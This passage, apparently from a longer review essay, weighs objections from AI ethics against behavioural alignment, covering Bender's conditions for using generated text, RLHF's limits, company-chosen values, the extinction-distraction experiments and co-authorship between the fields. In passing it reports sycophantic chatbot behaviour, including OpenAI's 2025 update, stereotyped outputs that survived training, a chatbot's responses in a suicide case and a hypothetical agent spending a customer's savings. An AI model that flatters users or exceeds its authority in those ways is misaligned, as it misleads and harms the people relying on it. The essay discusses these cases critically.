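Bender has asked the more basic question of whether anyone should be using generated text. *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023), a talk to students, sets out what a good use would require. Either only the form of the language must matter, or someone must be able to check the content thoroughly and efficiently. Fluent text must not mislead anyone, originality must not be necessary, and people must be able to identify and filter out bias and hateful content. The model's makers must also have used fair labour and no stolen data.

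Her candidates include a conversation partner for language learners, minor characters in video games, and help with short pieces of writing such as emails. Even for these, she asks whether the benefits outweigh the environmental and social harms. She rejects using a language model as a search engine. She says a model that is 95% accurate is arguably more dangerous in that role than one that is 70% accurate, presumably because people stop checking a source that is usually right.

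Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reach a similar position from safety engineering. They borrow the idea of a "curse of flexibility" from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of that field. Software can do so many things that its makers may be unable to say what it should do, or even what it should not do, and nobody can test a system without stated requirements. They conclude that AI developers should stop building and relying on large general-purpose models and instead develop smaller ones for limited purposes.

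On this view, if nobody can make a general text generator safe for uses that nobody can list, a company should keep it off the market rather than train it to behave better. The paper's harms support behavioural alignment only for models that someone releases, so that argument can't rule out keeping a model off the market.

The usual reply is that people already use these models. This is a good reason to improve the behaviour of ChatGPT, which teenagers use whether or not it should have been released. The reason is stronger for models whose parameters the public has downloaded, because nobody can recall every copy. But existing use doesn't justify releasing the next model. If it did, a company could defeat the objection by releasing its products quickly. Regulators can also order a company to withdraw a product or restrict its use, as they do with medicines.

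Limited-purpose systems would need standards of conduct too. Suppose a company builds a conversation partner for people learning Spanish. It hardly matters if the program says false things about its weekend, so it meets one of Bender's conditions. But it should not mock a learner's accent or make sexual remarks to a child. The company has to decide on such rules, then train the program to follow them or filter its output. Bender's conditions for safe use already include thorough testing for the intended purpose. A limited purpose helps by making the list of rules short enough to check, but checking that a program follows them is still behavioural alignment.

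### Products and moral agents

The 2023 statement suggests another objection, that talk of aligning a model treats a product as a moral agent. Alignment researchers do describe models as "honest" or as "trying" to help. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that training on human ratings makes the confusion worse, because it makes models sound more human. "I'm sorry" from a chatbot implies that it has feelings, and they think even "I" is misleading. A company that trains for helpfulness therefore risks deceiving users about what they are talking to.

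A toy company is responsible if the paint on its dolls poisons a child. To meet that responsibility, it needs a limit on the lead in its paint and a way to stay below it, but this doesn't make the doll a moral agent. A company that sells a chatbot is in a similar position. The law could make it liable for every harmful output, but its engineers would still have to know which outputs count as harmful and how to prevent them. According to the 2023 statement, companies should bear "the onus of creating tools that are safe to use", and they can't do that without some standard for what the tools do.

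This reply succeeds because behavioural alignment doesn't move responsibility from the company to the model, and a public standard can make it harder for the company to avoid responsibility. When OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, it relied on rules it had written for its users. A legal standard for how a chatbot must respond to someone who mentions suicide would let a court judge ChatGPT's responses as well as Raine's conduct.

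Such standards may become more important as systems do more on their own. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, autonomy makes it harder to trace who is accountable for what AI systems do. If an agent spends a customer's savings, the company that trained the model, the company that connected it to a bank and the customer who gave the instruction may blame one another. Saying "the builder" is accountable doesn't settle which of them should pay.

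The objection has some merit as a criticism of how people talk about alignment. A company that says its model "cares" about users invites them to trust the model as they would a person, and perhaps to forgive the company for failures. Developers could do the same technical work and call it product safety. They could also train models to sound less human, although Cheng and colleagues found that flattery did about as much harm in a neutral style as in a warm one.

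### Companies choose the values

Training a model towards a standard gives power to whoever chooses the standard, who at present is mostly the company. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic let paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Hiring raters from many countries may not make the result more diverse, because raters have a reason to give the answers they think their mostly Western employers want. The model may then present the values of dominant groups to everyone else as if those values were neutral.

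They also object that asking raters which of two answers is *less* harmful tolerates harm, since both answers may be bad. The mathematics of reward models supports this objection. A reward model predicts a rater's choice using only the difference between the two answers' scores, so a model that added ten points to every score would fit the ratings equally well. It can learn from comparisons that one answer is worse than another, but not the score at which an answer becomes unacceptable. A developer has to set that limit separately, for instance by asking raters whether an answer denigrates a protected group.

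Jessica Dai is more worried about money, and argues in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023) that companies' alignment research often turns into product development. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are reasonable goals for a chatbot that people will pay for, but it would be a coincidence if they were also what prevents catastrophe. She compares training on human ratings to the focus groups that companies have long used to design products.

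Dai adds that this kind of training makes a chatbot sound good without necessarily changing what is underneath. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both described someone shy, studious and diligent whose parents had high expectations. Two replies are only an anecdote, but Hofmann and colleagues later found dialect prejudice that had survived training, which is much better evidence for the same point. OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025 also fits her account, because the company had trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers.

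Dai objects that the companies that gain most from selling AI also decide what counts as making it safe. She says explicitly that she isn't asking anyone to stop alignment research. A natural response is to give the public more say in deciding what counts as safe.

Public control answers the objection in principle, but little of it exists now. California's law on companion chatbots sets rules about suicide, disclosure and sexual content for children, and leaves nearly everything else to the operator. Public control also has dangers, because a government can use the same techniques to make chatbots avoid criticizing it. A legislature that sets standards would therefore have to be open to challenge.

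Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues consider value alignment "an impossible task" from a purely technical point of view, because values differ between communities and keep changing. They are right that no training method can satisfy everyone. But a company doesn't need to work out everyone's values to forbid its chatbot from encouraging a child to kill himself, and it can test whether the chatbot follows that rule.

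### Labour, data and power

Better answers from models would do little about most of the harms described in the 2023 statement. Training a chatbot not to repeat stereotypes could make its text less oppressive, but artists whose pictures the company had taken would still be unpaid. If the training makes the product more attractive, it may also give the company more power.

Training a model on human ratings can also add to the harm done to workers, since somebody has to read and rate the abusive output. Companies can use a language model to do the rating instead, at about a tenth of the cost according to an estimate cited by Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues. That would spare some people distressing work, but it would also take away their income and make it even harder to say whose values the ratings express. Some underpaid raters may already be passing their work to language models, so a company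 could be training its model on another model's preferences while believing that they come from people.

But training that remedies only some harms still helps the people it protects. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to kill himself is better off if developers have trained it not to say yes, even though that training does nothing for the artist. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues call training from feedback "woefully insufficient" for safety but concede that it partly succeeds in making output more predictable, safe and controllable. They also say that it does not lead to "increased system safety". That is consistent with their concession only if "system" includes the company, the users and the institutions around the model, as it does in safety engineering.

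But the objection's main point, that other harms need other remedies, is still correct. Artists need enforceable rights over their work, raters need better pay and working conditions, and competition law may be the best response to concentrated power. A chatbot's good behavior is not evidence that the company treats its raters well.

A partial remedy could even do damage if it made the other remedies less likely, for example by persuading legislators that the problem was solved. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether better-behaved chatbots have this effect. Researchers have tested a related claim, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms.

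### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

The 2023 statement called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse. A *Nature* editorial that year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. All participants then rated risks such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses.

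The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

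However, in one result from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers were testing many hypotheses, which makes it easier to find an effect by chance, and after they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, the estimated effect was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

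The study is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. It can't show what happens after years of such coverage, and it measures what the public thinks, not what institutions do. Critics also worry about research money, talented people and politicians' time, which are all limited. A foundation that spends its whole budget on preventing takeover has nothing left for studying biased hiring programs, even if its staff worry about both. Dai also claims that talk of all-powerful AI encourages people to trust it with important decisions, a claim the experiments were not designed to settle.

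### How far the two fields work apart

A division of labour might do no harm if alignment researchers and AI ethicists shared out the problems between them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how often the two groups work together. They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and looked at who had written papers together.

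They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field, with separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The three numbers fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out everyone with a "mixed" record, so the 83.1% seems to describe only specialists. That would exclude many people, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Specialists do favor collaborators from their own field, since only about half of their collaborations would be within one field if they chose partners without regard to it.

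Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of researchers, one from each field, were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. They found that 16.9% of pairs were, compared with an expected 21.5% if the field labels had been random. They call the connections fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so much of this fragility probably comes from the whole network's dependence on a few prolific people.

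Co-authorship doesn't capture everything researchers learn from each other. For example, OpenAI's alignment team cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its InstructGPT paper, but a study of joint papers would miss this because the two teams wrote nothing together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this limit and suggest what each field could offer the other. Safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of a model could help ethicists audit it for bias, and ethicists' experience of consulting affected people could help decide which values a model should follow.

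The two fields overlap in subject more than the public argument suggests. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found a great deal of work on immediate, practical problems. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh warns that equating safety with preventing extinction can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and can put off lawmakers who think it sounds like science fiction. That would hurt alignment researchers too, because even modest rules on how companies test their models would be harder to pass.

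The same two researchers distinguish four ways people in the two fields treat each other. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists these as radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. The 2023 statement comes close to confrontation. Mitchell, who helped write it, bridged the two fields in her Senate testimony a year and a half later.
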